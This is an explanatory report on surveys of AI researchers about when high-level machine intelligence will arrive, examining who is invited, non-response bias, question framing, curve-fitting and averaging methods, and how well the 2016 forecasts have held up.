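# Who answers AI researcher surveys on AGI timing, and how far their answers can be trusted

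## Whom the surveys invite and who answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, rather than a single job such as translation or chess. People disagree about where the threshold lies and when a system will cross it. One way to estimate the timing is to ask AI researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted 19 such surveys, the earliest from 1972.

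The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with outside collaborators in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time inviting people who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists the New York Times, the Economist and Politico among the places that cited that round. How well the results represent AI researchers' views depends first on who was invited and who answered.

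### What the respondents forecast

The headline date comes from a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) rather than AGI. HLMI is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so a machine that could outdo every surgeon counts even if no hospital buys one. They must also assume that science continues without major disruption, so a respondent who expects a ruinous war in the meantime has to leave it out of the estimate.

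Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They wanted to capture what others call "human-level AI" or "general AI", and adapted their definition from an earlier survey. That survey asked about a machine that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, whereas HLMI must do every task better than human workers and at lower cost. Many people would call something well short of that AGI. A researcher could consistently expect AGI in the looser sense within a few years and still give a distant date for HLMI.

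A smaller group of respondents gets a second version of the question, on "full automation of labor" (FAOL). An occupation becomes fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when that holds for every occupation. As with HLMI, the test is whether someone could build the machines, regardless of whether employers would use them. As defined, FAOL is nearly the same event as HLMI, but respondents put it decades later. When a news story gives a survey date for "AGI", the date usually comes from the HLMI question, but it can come from the FAOL question.

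### The 2023 round, step by step

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) gives the fullest account of the method and covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. For 2023, the sampling frame (the list from which a survey draws the people it invites) was everyone who had published in 2022 at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the Journal of Machine Learning Research.

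The original list had about 21,800 names. The team searched the papers and other public sources for email addresses and found 20,066, of which 1,607 bounced or failed. The remaining 18,459 yielded 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%, or a little under 13% of the original list. The response count excludes another 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing. Of those who started answering, 95% finished.

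Anyone named on one qualifying paper qualifies as an "expert" here, so a doctoral student who was fourth author on a first publication counts as much as the head of a laboratory. In the 2016 round, the median respondent had been in the field for six years. An engineer who trains large models at a company but publishes nothing cannot be invited, however much he or she knows about where the technology is heading, and a higher response rate would not change that. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged the same weakness in their own survey, which drew on two of these conferences and may give too little weight to industry researchers who work on products.

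The invitation deliberately described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people with strong feelings about AI's dangers would have less reason to opt in or out. But the emails included some of the authors' names and affiliations and linked to earlier ESPAI surveys, so anyone who clicked the links or had taken part before could roughly guess what the survey would ask.

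The team also paid respondents. To test whether payment raised the response rate, it set aside two pilot groups, each about 5% of the addresses, and offered one of them $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. The paid group answered at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the other pilot group. The payment was generous for a survey with a median length of 16 minutes, and was meant to draw in people with no particular interest in the topic. The team announced the survey before sending invitations and followed up with at least four reminders. The pilot began on October 11, 2023, the main mailing began on October 15, and the survey closed on October 24.

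Respondents did not all see the same questions. The survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, and each person gave dates for only four. Most other questions likewise went to a random fraction of the sample. A question with a few hundred answers can therefore look like one that most people refused, which has caused some confusion. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the survey's leader, Katja Grace, answers common criticisms, reports that on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The HLMI date for 2023 is based on answers from 1,714 people and the FAOL date on answers from 774.

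Respondents were also randomly assigned one of two question framings, which they kept throughout. Half got the fixed-probabilities framing and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. The other half got the fixed-years framing and estimated the chance that it would arrive within set periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years.

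Either way the result is three points per person, each pairing a year with a probability. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to those points, using a standard family called the gamma distribution. Then they averaged the curves. If F<sub>i</sub>(t) is respondent i's probability that HLMI arrives by year t, the aggregate forecast for n respondents is

F(t) = (1/n) × [F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)]

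and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. For 2023 that year was 2047. The same curve reached 10% in 2027. So "2047" is the point at which the respondents' averaged probability passes one half, and it need not match the date that a typical respondent would name. Nor does a gamma curve leave room for doubt about whether the thing will happen at all, since, as Zhang and colleagues observe, it always climbs to 100% in the end. The ESPAI team dealt with answers such as "never" by entering 100 million years.

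### The rounds side by side

| Survey | Sampling frame | Responses | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | All authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (separate) | All authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2018 | 524 | 20% or 17% | 2060, on a looser definition |
| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS and ICML in 2021 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
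| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The 2022 round reached only half of the eligible authors because the organisers split the collected addresses with another survey. The random split reduces precision but doesn't introduce bias. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 forecast as 2059, and the later paper gives 2060, which is not a meaningful difference. The averaging method can move the date further. Zhang and colleagues reworked the 2016 answers with a different method and got 2058 instead of the original 2061.

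The number of respondents nearly quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, entirely because more people were invited; the response rate fell slightly. The larger sample reduces random error, which is why the margin of uncertainty around the 2023 curve is narrower, but it does not correct the bias that arises if people who do not reply think differently from those who do. Inviting a wider group seems not to have distorted the comparison with earlier years, since the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample.

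AI Impacts argues that ESPAI's 15% response rate is ordinary or better for a survey of this type. Its main evidence is a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of about 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people. That analysis was two decades old by the time of the 2023 survey, and it covers surveys of every sort. A more recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues is a closer comparison. It recruited in a similar way and got a 4% response rate. ESPAI does well by that comparison, but about 85% of the people it reached did not answer.

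The 2019 survey shows how a response rate can vary with who is counted as contacted. Some of its authors had worked on the 2016 survey, but it was a separate project and defined HLMI less strictly, as machines collectively able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, the team divides 524 responses by the 2,652 conference authors it contacted and gets 20%. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues divide the same 524 by 3,030 and get 17%. The larger total includes people from the 2016 survey whom the team contacted again, but adding all 352 of them to the 2,652 still leaves 26 people unaccounted for.

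Neither figure describes the forecasts very well. Of the 524, 214 skipped the forecasting questions, and another 14 gave answers that were unintelligible or logically impossible. That left 296 people, about 11% of the 2,652. Differences of a few percentage points between these surveys' response rates are hard to interpret without knowing whom each survey counts in the numerator and denominator.

### Who runs the survey and who pays

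Grace has led all four rounds. TIME's *Katja Grace* describes her as co-founder and lead researcher of AI Impacts. Her co-authors on the 2016 round came from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and from Yale, and those on later rounds came from the universities of Bonn and Oxford, among other places. The funders named in the 2025 paper are Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which have given heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI. The FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 round but never paid for it, because the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund went bankrupt.

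Critics bring this up because the survey also asks about human extinction, and AI Impacts belongs to a community that takes that prospect seriously. They suspect that the group might frame its questions to get worried answers, or that its name on an invitation might attract people who already agree with it. AI Impacts replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to flatter anyone, and that much of the money it raised went directly to respondents to reduce bias. It also reports that invitations with different logos and affiliations drew similar response rates.

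The reply about money is an adequate answer to the charge of deliberate bias, but a weaker one to the milder complaint that people who worry about AI chose the questions. However, the team registered its 2023 analysis plan in advance, has posted the anonymised answers and the full questionnaire, and has kept the wording almost unchanged since 2016. Outsiders who suspect a slant can check for it. The timing questions, which are the relevant ones for AGI dates, also contain nothing about risk.

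### The newest rounds

When Grace wrote the FAQ, the results of the 2024 round were still "coming soon". AI Impacts has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle describes the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The accompanying description of it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time cannot be right, because the 2023 survey had nearly twice as many respondents. The 2047 date comes from answers researchers gave in October 2023, and the subtitle of the newer results suggests that researchers have since come to expect an earlier date.

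Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in the online newspaper Digital Journal in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in another survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. No link between that survey and AI Impacts has been established, so it should not be counted as a fifth ESPAI round unless one is found. Its headline result concerns what researchers want to happen, not when they expect HLMI. The nearest ESPAI question, from 2023, asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity. 35% chose a pace slower than the current one, and 39% chose a faster one.

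## Comparisons of respondents and non-respondents

About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not reply, so the survey may have non-response bias, the error that arises when people who do not reply hold different views from those who do. The low response rate alone does not show that this bias exists. If the non-respondents would have given the same dates on average, their absence only makes the survey's estimates less precise.

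### How much error a 15% response rate allows

The average view of everyone contacted is a weighted mix of the respondents' average and the non-respondents' average. Subtracting that mix from the respondents' average gives the error that comes from relying on respondents alone:

bias of the respondents' mean = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' mean − non-respondents' mean)

At a response rate of 15%, the first factor is 0.85. If non-respondents would, on average, predict HLMI ten years later than respondents do, the survey's date is 8.5 years too early. If they would predict it one year later, the error is about ten months.

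The formula holds exactly for the average probability in ESPAI for any given year, because that figure is a mean. It does not apply directly to the headline date, which is the year when the average reaches 50%. In the 2023 survey, respondents' average probability for 2047 was 50%. If non-respondents would have averaged 40%, the average for everyone contacted would be 41.5%, and their 50% date would be later than 2047.

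Without assumptions about the 85% who did not respond, the survey shows very little about the views of everyone contacted. If half of the respondents hold some view, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.5%, if no non-respondent agrees with them, to 92.5%, if every non-respondent does. Neither extreme is realistic, but narrowing the range requires evidence about the non-respondents.

### What public records show

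Some information about researchers is public, so survey teams can learn about those who didn't respond. Grace and colleagues (2016 and 2023) and Zhang and colleagues (2019) drew a random sample of non-respondents for each survey, looked them up online and compared them with respondents. In the table, the respondents' figure comes first in each pair.

| | ESPAI 2016 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | ESPAI 2023 |
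|---|---|---|---|
| People compared | 406 and 399 | 524 and 446 | 369 and 589 |
| Standing in the field | Mean citations 2,741 and 4,528 | Mean h-index 14.4 and 19.7 | Authors with 1,000 or more citations answered at 69% of the overall rate |
| Workplace | Not reported | In academia: 80% and 68% | Industry researchers 61% as common among respondents |
| Gender | Women: 5.4% and 10.0% | Men: 91% and 89% | Women 66% as common among respondents |
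| Asia | Studied there as undergraduates: 30.5% and 34.3% | Studied there as undergraduates: 39% and 43% | People in Asia answered at 84% of the overall rate |

(A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of his or her papers have at least 20 citations each. The 406 respondents in the 2016 column are a puzzle, since the paper otherwise counts 352.)

In all three surveys, respondents were less established than non-respondents. In 2016, respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and had about 40% fewer citations. Both differences were statistically significant, as was the difference in gender, although Grace and colleagues described the 2016 differences as small. In 2019, a third of respondents were still doctoral students, compared with a fifth of non-respondents.

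Their better argument is that respondents' standing in the field makes no difference to their answers. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected HLMI in the 2016 survey, and Grace and colleagues found the same in 2023. The 2023 test is weak, though, because it split just over 200 people into four groups, the smallest with 36 members, and opinions vary so widely that it could easily miss a gap of several years between groups.

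The largest gap in the 2023 column is the industry figure, which implies that roughly 10% of the industry researchers contacted answered, against 15% overall. This gap would distort the dates only if industry researchers expect HLMI at a different time from others, and most of the characteristics the team checked had no significant association with the dates people gave. On a separate question, women expected less extreme outcomes from HLMI, good or bad, but they make up only about one in ten of the people contacted, so their non-response can't have moved the overall results far.

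The 2019 comparison covers all 524 people who responded, but only 296 of them had usable forecasts. It does not show whether those 296 resembled the other 228.

### Correcting for region

Forecasts did differ by where respondents had studied. In 2023, those who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. People in Asia were also less likely to answer, so the survey has too few of them, and the size of the resulting error is easy to estimate.

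Of the 1,609 respondents in the regional breakdown, 624 (38.8%) had studied in Asia. If people who studied in Asia answered at 84% of the overall rate, they made up 38.8 ÷ 0.84, or 46.2%, of those contacted. Raising their share by 7.4 percentage points makes the average date earlier by 0.074 × 11 years, or about ten months. AI Impacts is therefore right that this bias makes AI look further off than it should.

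The calculation combines figures for two different groups. In the paper, the 84% refers to people located in Asia and the 11 years to people who studied there, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* applies the 84% to people who studied there. The groups overlap only partly. Among the 2019 respondents, 39% had studied in Asia and 12% worked there. By place of study, the 2019 respondents and non-respondents differed by four percentage points, which would reduce the correction to about four months, though it is too small to matter on either reading.

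### Opinions that nobody measured

Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the people who answer think like the people who don't. But two professors could be the same age, both educated in Beijing, and have the same number of citations, yet respond differently to the survey. One might fill it in because she finds the question of human-level AI interesting, while the other deletes the email because he thinks the question is nonsense. They match on every line of the table above, so adjusting for region or seniority cannot recover the second professor's answer. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that they could not rule out this kind of bias.

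The direct remedy is to go back to people who refused and press them to answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried this in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the survey from which ESPAI adapted its definition of HLMI. In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. They worried that people who found the whole idea confused would not reply, although their letter had asked for responses even from those who thought the exercise futile. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, declined. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, adding that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided.

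Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of the field's 100 most cited authors, and emailed them personally to explain why their answers mattered. Three replied. The two highly cited authors gave 50% dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) well before their group's average. The conference participant gave a date before that group's mean but 55 years after its median. Müller and Bostrom cautiously concluded that they had no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies out of 28 are weak evidence. Their averages also left out seven respondents who answered "never" to the 50% question, so firm doubters could be missing from the results even if they took part.

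AI Impacts also learned little in 2024, when it gave people a link to explain why they did not want to take the survey. It reported that 12 of the tens of thousands of people contacted used the link. Two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, such as not wanting to help the case for slowing AI down.

Non-respondents' opinions are on record in one case. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. They got 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the earlier answers. In 2016 those 49 people had put the 50% date for HLMI at 2062, while the 2016 respondents as a whole had put it at 2058. The people who dropped out had therefore expected HLMI slightly sooner than those who stayed. With only 49 people, the four-year difference may well be chance, and part of it may come from region, because Asian-educated researchers were less likely to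 reply the second time. The comparison also leaves out people who, like Dreyfus, were unwilling to answer even once. It is still evidence about non-respondents' dates, and it does not support the suspicion that they expect HLMI later.

### The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum

The fullest public dispute about the response rate followed AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. A commenter called lilly, a member of that community who admitted wanting to believe the results, argued that they deserved little weight. Lilly wrote that many AI researchers are not worried about AI, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. According to lilly, the consensus is that response rates below about 70% raise concerns about bias, and leading medical journals ask for more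 than 60% or 65%.

With a ten-year gap between respondents and non-respondents, the formula gives an error of three years at a 70% response rate, compared with 8.5 years at 15%. The worst-case range for a view held by half of respondents also shrinks to between 35% and 65%. But meeting a threshold doesn't guarantee a small error. A 70% response rate with a 30-year gap produces a larger error than a 15% response rate with a ten-year gap. A threshold is useful to journal editors because they know the response rate but not the gap.

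A high response rate can be a sign of an unusual group, because people who care about a subject are more likely to answer surveys about it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the highest response rate, 65%, came from people attending AGI conferences that they had organised or hosted. These attendees gave a median date of 2040, and Müller and Bostrom regarded them as inclined towards early dates. The response rate was 10% among members of the Greek AI association and 29% among the most cited authors, but both groups gave a median date of 2050.

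AI Impacts' appeal to typical response rates does not show that a low rate is harmless. Large mailings may usually get few replies, as Hamilton's 2003 analysis suggests, but those few replies can still be unrepresentative. As lilly pointed out, Hamilton's median of 26% is also well above ESPAI's 15%, and few of the surveys behind it are likely to have paid as generously as ESPAI. ESPAI does compare well with other surveys of AI researchers. O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%, a 2022 survey of computational linguists cited by Grace and colleagues had about 5% (327 of 6,323), and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had 10% (111 of 1,090). ESPAI's organisers have clearly worked harder than most, but in all of these surveys of AI researchers, including ESPAI, at least five in six of the people contacted did not reply.

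Another commenter estimated how large the bias could plausibly be. In the survey, about 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as the rest, the true figure would be about 20%. The commenter thought a threefold effect implausible, since the largest demographic differences were about one and a half times, and guessed that the true figure was between 30% and 50%. By the same reasoning, if half of respondents expect HLMI by a certain year, and people who expect this were one and a half times as likely to answer, the true share is 40%.

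This is the most useful contribution to the exchange because it gives an estimate that someone could check, instead of arguing about whether a 15% response rate is respectable. But the factor of one and a half comes from differences in workplace and seniority, and the dispute is about whether researchers' opinions affect their decision to answer more than those do.

Lilly also suggested that a better design would be to invite 4,000 researchers at random and offer each $100. If 30% answered, the payments would total $120,000, less than the $138,000 that lilly estimated for the 2023 survey. Grace replied that a $100 offer the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe. Doubling the response rate to 30% would not remove much bias. If respondents and non-respondents differed by ten years on average, the survey's average would still be off by seven.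 Higher payments would be more useful for comparing people who answer readily with people who answer only for more money. If the two groups give similar dates, the remaining non-response is less worrying. AI Impacts also names paying some respondents more as a way to estimate the bias.

### Do the defences work for dates?

In most of its replies, AI Impacts defends its extinction figures, because those are what critics attack. It claims that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The public argument would be much the same if the true median were 4% or 7%, so even a good deal of bias would matter little. Bias matters more for the HLMI date, because an error of eight years would change the headline.

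The invitation named AI progress as the subject but left out risk, which guards well against self-selection in the extinction figures but poorly in the dates. People who find forecasts of AI progress absurd or fascinating could have decided whether to respond on that basis, and those attitudes are likely to correlate with the dates they would give.

The 95% completion rate in the 2023 survey shows that few people who started it gave up when they saw the questions. The rate doesn't cover the roughly 15,000 people who had a working address and never opened the survey, and it was much lower in 2022, when only 73% of respondents finished. Completion rates also miss unusable answers to questions about dates. In 2023 Grace and colleagues discarded about 1,350 of 17,793 answers on the timing of HLMI and other milestones, or nearly 8%, mostly because they were incomplete or gave probabilities that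 fell over time, which is impossible.

AI Impacts also points out that few respondents were enthusiasts. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% said so about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if that 7.6% expected HLMI 20 years sooner than everyone else, removing them would move the average by only a year and a half. However, these percentages exclude people who chose the next option down, "a lot", which meant having thought enough to hold one's own views. On the question about social effects, 1,113 people chose one of those two options, and 621 chose one of the bottom two. Without knowing how non-respondents would have answered, we can't tell whether those 1,113 people were overrepresented.

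AI Impacts has a stronger argument that enthusiasts are not producing the 5% median for extinction, because respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as the whole sample. The same check would be simple to run for HLMI dates, but the published breakdowns of those dates are by region, time in the field, citations and publication venue, not by how much respondents had thought about the subject.

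### People the surveys never invite

The sampling frame leaves out some experts, including laboratory staff who do not publish. The bias from this coverage gap follows the same formula as non-response bias, with the share of experts left out replacing the non-response rate. Nobody has counted these experts, so both factors in the formula are unknown.

Surveying a wider range of published researchers seems to change the forecasts little. In 2023, the HLMI dates of authors from the four added venues differed by only three months from those of NeurIPS and ICML authors. Toby Walsh's 2017 survey asked other specialists an almost identical question. The median date was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 among the machine-learning authors whom Grace and colleagues had surveyed.

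Industry is harder to judge. Field asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), defining AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Academics and industry staff gave similar answers. Academics averaged 3.18 and industry staff 2.93 on whether AGI is too far away to worry about, and 2.40 and 2.29 on whether existing machine-learning methods can produce it. AI safety researchers differed widely from both groups, averaging 1.86 on the first question and 3.57 on the second. But only 18 of the respondents worked in industry and about ten in safety, most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, and Field did not ask anyone to give a date for AGI.

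"Industry" also includes more than the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind explicitly aim to build general AI, and people who choose to work towards it probably think it achievable. The AGI conference participants in Müller and Bostrom's survey had made a similar choice, and their median date was ten years earlier than that of the most cited authors. If laboratory staff lean the same way, leaving many of them out makes the ESPAI dates later than a full survey of experts would give. The evidence for this is weak, because the poll covered only 72 conference participants and is more than a decade old, and Grace and colleagues do not report frontier-laboratory staff separately from the rest of industry.

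## How consistent and how accurate the answers have been

Even a survey that everyone answered could give an unreliable date for AGI. Respondents might have no settled opinion, so that small changes in wording would change their answers, or they might have a settled opinion that is wrong. ESPAI gives some evidence on both points because its organisers randomly varied the wording and some of the developments they asked about in 2016 have since happened.

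### Two wordings, two dates

Because ESPAI assigns its two framings at random, a large gap between the groups must come from the wording. In 2023, the 875 people given the fixed-probabilities framing put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. The 837 given the fixed-years framing put it 34 years away, in 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

The raw answers tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) show the conflict more plainly. People asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of HLMI gave a median of 20. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30%, when consistency would require about 50%. Levermore (2023), who scored the 2016 forecasts for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, quotes a similar result from that round, with 40 years for an even chance but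 only a 30% chance within 40 years. The effect is weaker for narrower questions. In a sample of ten tasks from 2016, Levermore found that the fixed-years framing gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know which framing is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Framing affects comparisons between rounds less, because the wording stayed the same. In 2023 even the fixed-years group expected a shorter wait than the combined 2022 forecast implied, so the wording did not cause the move towards earlier dates. Oddly, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, while the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by an average of one year.

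### Every task, but not every job

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger, and it has appeared in every round for which Grace and colleagues give figures.

| Round | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% | Gap at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

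An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why any occupation would take another 69 years to automate.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or collapses. The FAOL group also had to estimate when four specific occupations would be automated and name one likely to be among the last automated, and thinking about a hard case may have led them to give later dates. When the team tested its questions on people, some seemed to think that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not. Some also seemed to think that full automation requires employers to adopt the machines, which the question explicitly rules out.

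The explanation about physical work fits poorly with the occupations that respondents named as the last to be automated. The largest group of answers, 91, fell under computing and mathematics, and the next largest, 77, under the sciences. Thinking about the last occupation can't explain the whole gap either. Respondents estimated when surgeons and AI researchers would be automated before they reached that question. The 50% dates for both were already later than the HLMI date, although HLMI covers everything that surgeons and AI researchers do.

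Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time, then calculated how long the rest would take at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak evidence for the HLMI date. But nobody knows how many areas of AI must reach human level before machines can do everything, and most respondents thought progress was speeding up.

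### How three answers become one date

The gamma curve fits some respondents' answers closely. For example, someone who gave the median answers under the fixed-probabilities framing in 2023 would put the chance of HLMI at 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve through the 50% point can also give 10% at 5 years and 88% at 50.

Some respondents' answers fit a gamma curve badly. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but will usually miss a third, and Adamczewski found that the original fitting method sometimes ignored the third point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve showed 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

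The method of averaging matters more. Suppose three respondents give a 2%, a 10% and a 90% chance of HLMI by 2040. Their mean is 34% and their median is 10%. ESPAI uses the mean, so a confident minority can raise the early part of the curve, and a sceptical minority can lower the later part. With the median, the curve starts lower and ends higher, but the 50% date for HLMI stays close to 2047. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

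Treating the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) questions as two wordings of one question, and pooling the answers with equal weight, was the main reason the headline estimate changed.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
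| HLMI and FAOL pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts the FAOL date at 2110, six years before the published one.)

The argument for pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers is that readers otherwise pick the date they like or the one they have heard of. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The argument against pooling is that the pooled date, 2073, is a compromise between two groups whose dates are about seven decades apart, and there is no particular reason to weight them equally. But the original analysis already makes a similar compromise between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups. The October 2023 survey can therefore yield 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116, depending on which answers the analyst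 uses and how the analyst combines them.

More usefully, the reanalysis shows how widely the answers vary. A quarter of respondents put the chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048 below 1%, and a quarter put it above 60%. The narrow band around the curve in the original graphs shows only how precisely the team estimated the average, though a casual reader could easily mistake it for agreement. Some of the spread comes from differences in question wording, so Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

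### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Most of the HLMI forecast can't be checked yet. The 2016 curve gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and it did not arrive by then, as one would expect under that forecast and almost any later one. Forecasts for narrower tasks are easier to score.

Levermore judged from public evidence that AI could do 10 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey by February 2023. The respondents' median answers under the fixed-probabilities framing implied about nine. Levermore also calculated their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given for each task and the result, with 1 for a task AI could do and 0 for one it could not. Lower is better, and the respondents scored 0.21, while answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long, or to come one and a half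 times as fast.

The respondents' score of 0.21 is decent but not remarkable. Giving every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that had actually happened, would have scored the same. But choosing 31% would have required hindsight, and Levermore's practice of rounding probabilities down made the respondents' score somewhat worse. The respondents also had some idea of which tasks would come first. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, the score worsened to 0.31, though that shuffle was unlucky and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

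The score also depends on some debatable verdicts about which tasks AI had done. According to a note on Rethink Priorities' version of the analysis, the score was 0.19 until Levermore changed the verdict on two tasks. Levermore judged that AI had progressed faster than respondents expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. Respondents had given AI even odds of doing each of three tasks within six years (folding laundry, winning at StarCraft and winning at Angry Birds), and Levermore counted none of them as done.

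When Levermore scored the forecasts, only eight of the 32 tasks had passed the date by which the median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of doing them. By late 2026, 28 had, so a new count could test far more of the forecasts. The other four, which respondents had put 20 to 50 years away, were translating a newly discovered language, writing a bestseller, winning the Putnam mathematics competition, and proving theorems good enough for the top journals.

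### A theorem before a novel

The respondents' clearest wrong forecast has been about mathematics. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, they expected AI to be able to write a New York Times bestseller by about 2030, but not to solve a long-standing mathematical problem until 2050. For the mathematics task, an AI system is given a list of famous unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to solve one without further human input.

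On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. One could therefore question whether the agents worked "without further human input", but that would not account for a difference of 24 years.

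It is harder to say whether AI can already write a bestseller, because the story only has to be "good enough" for the list and doesn't have to be published. Either way, the prediction that the novel would come 20 years before the theorem was badly wrong, since AI would have had to be writing bestsellers in 2006.

A 50% chance by 2050 leaves plenty of room for an earlier arrival, so this one case does not refute the whole forecast. A more recent group of forecasters did better. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly, how likely AI was to solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 60% among the experts. The solution came within about a year of the survey. The experts had disagreed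 widely, with a quarter giving about 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

### Why early arrivals dominate the count

Counting surprises like this one exaggerates how often AI researchers expect progress too late, because tasks that arrive early are counted first. Suppose researchers give 20 tasks a 50% date of 2033 and are right on average, so that ten arrive before 2033 and ten after. In December 2026, the only tasks that can be counted are those that have already arrived, and all of them are early. No one can count the late ones as late until after 2033.

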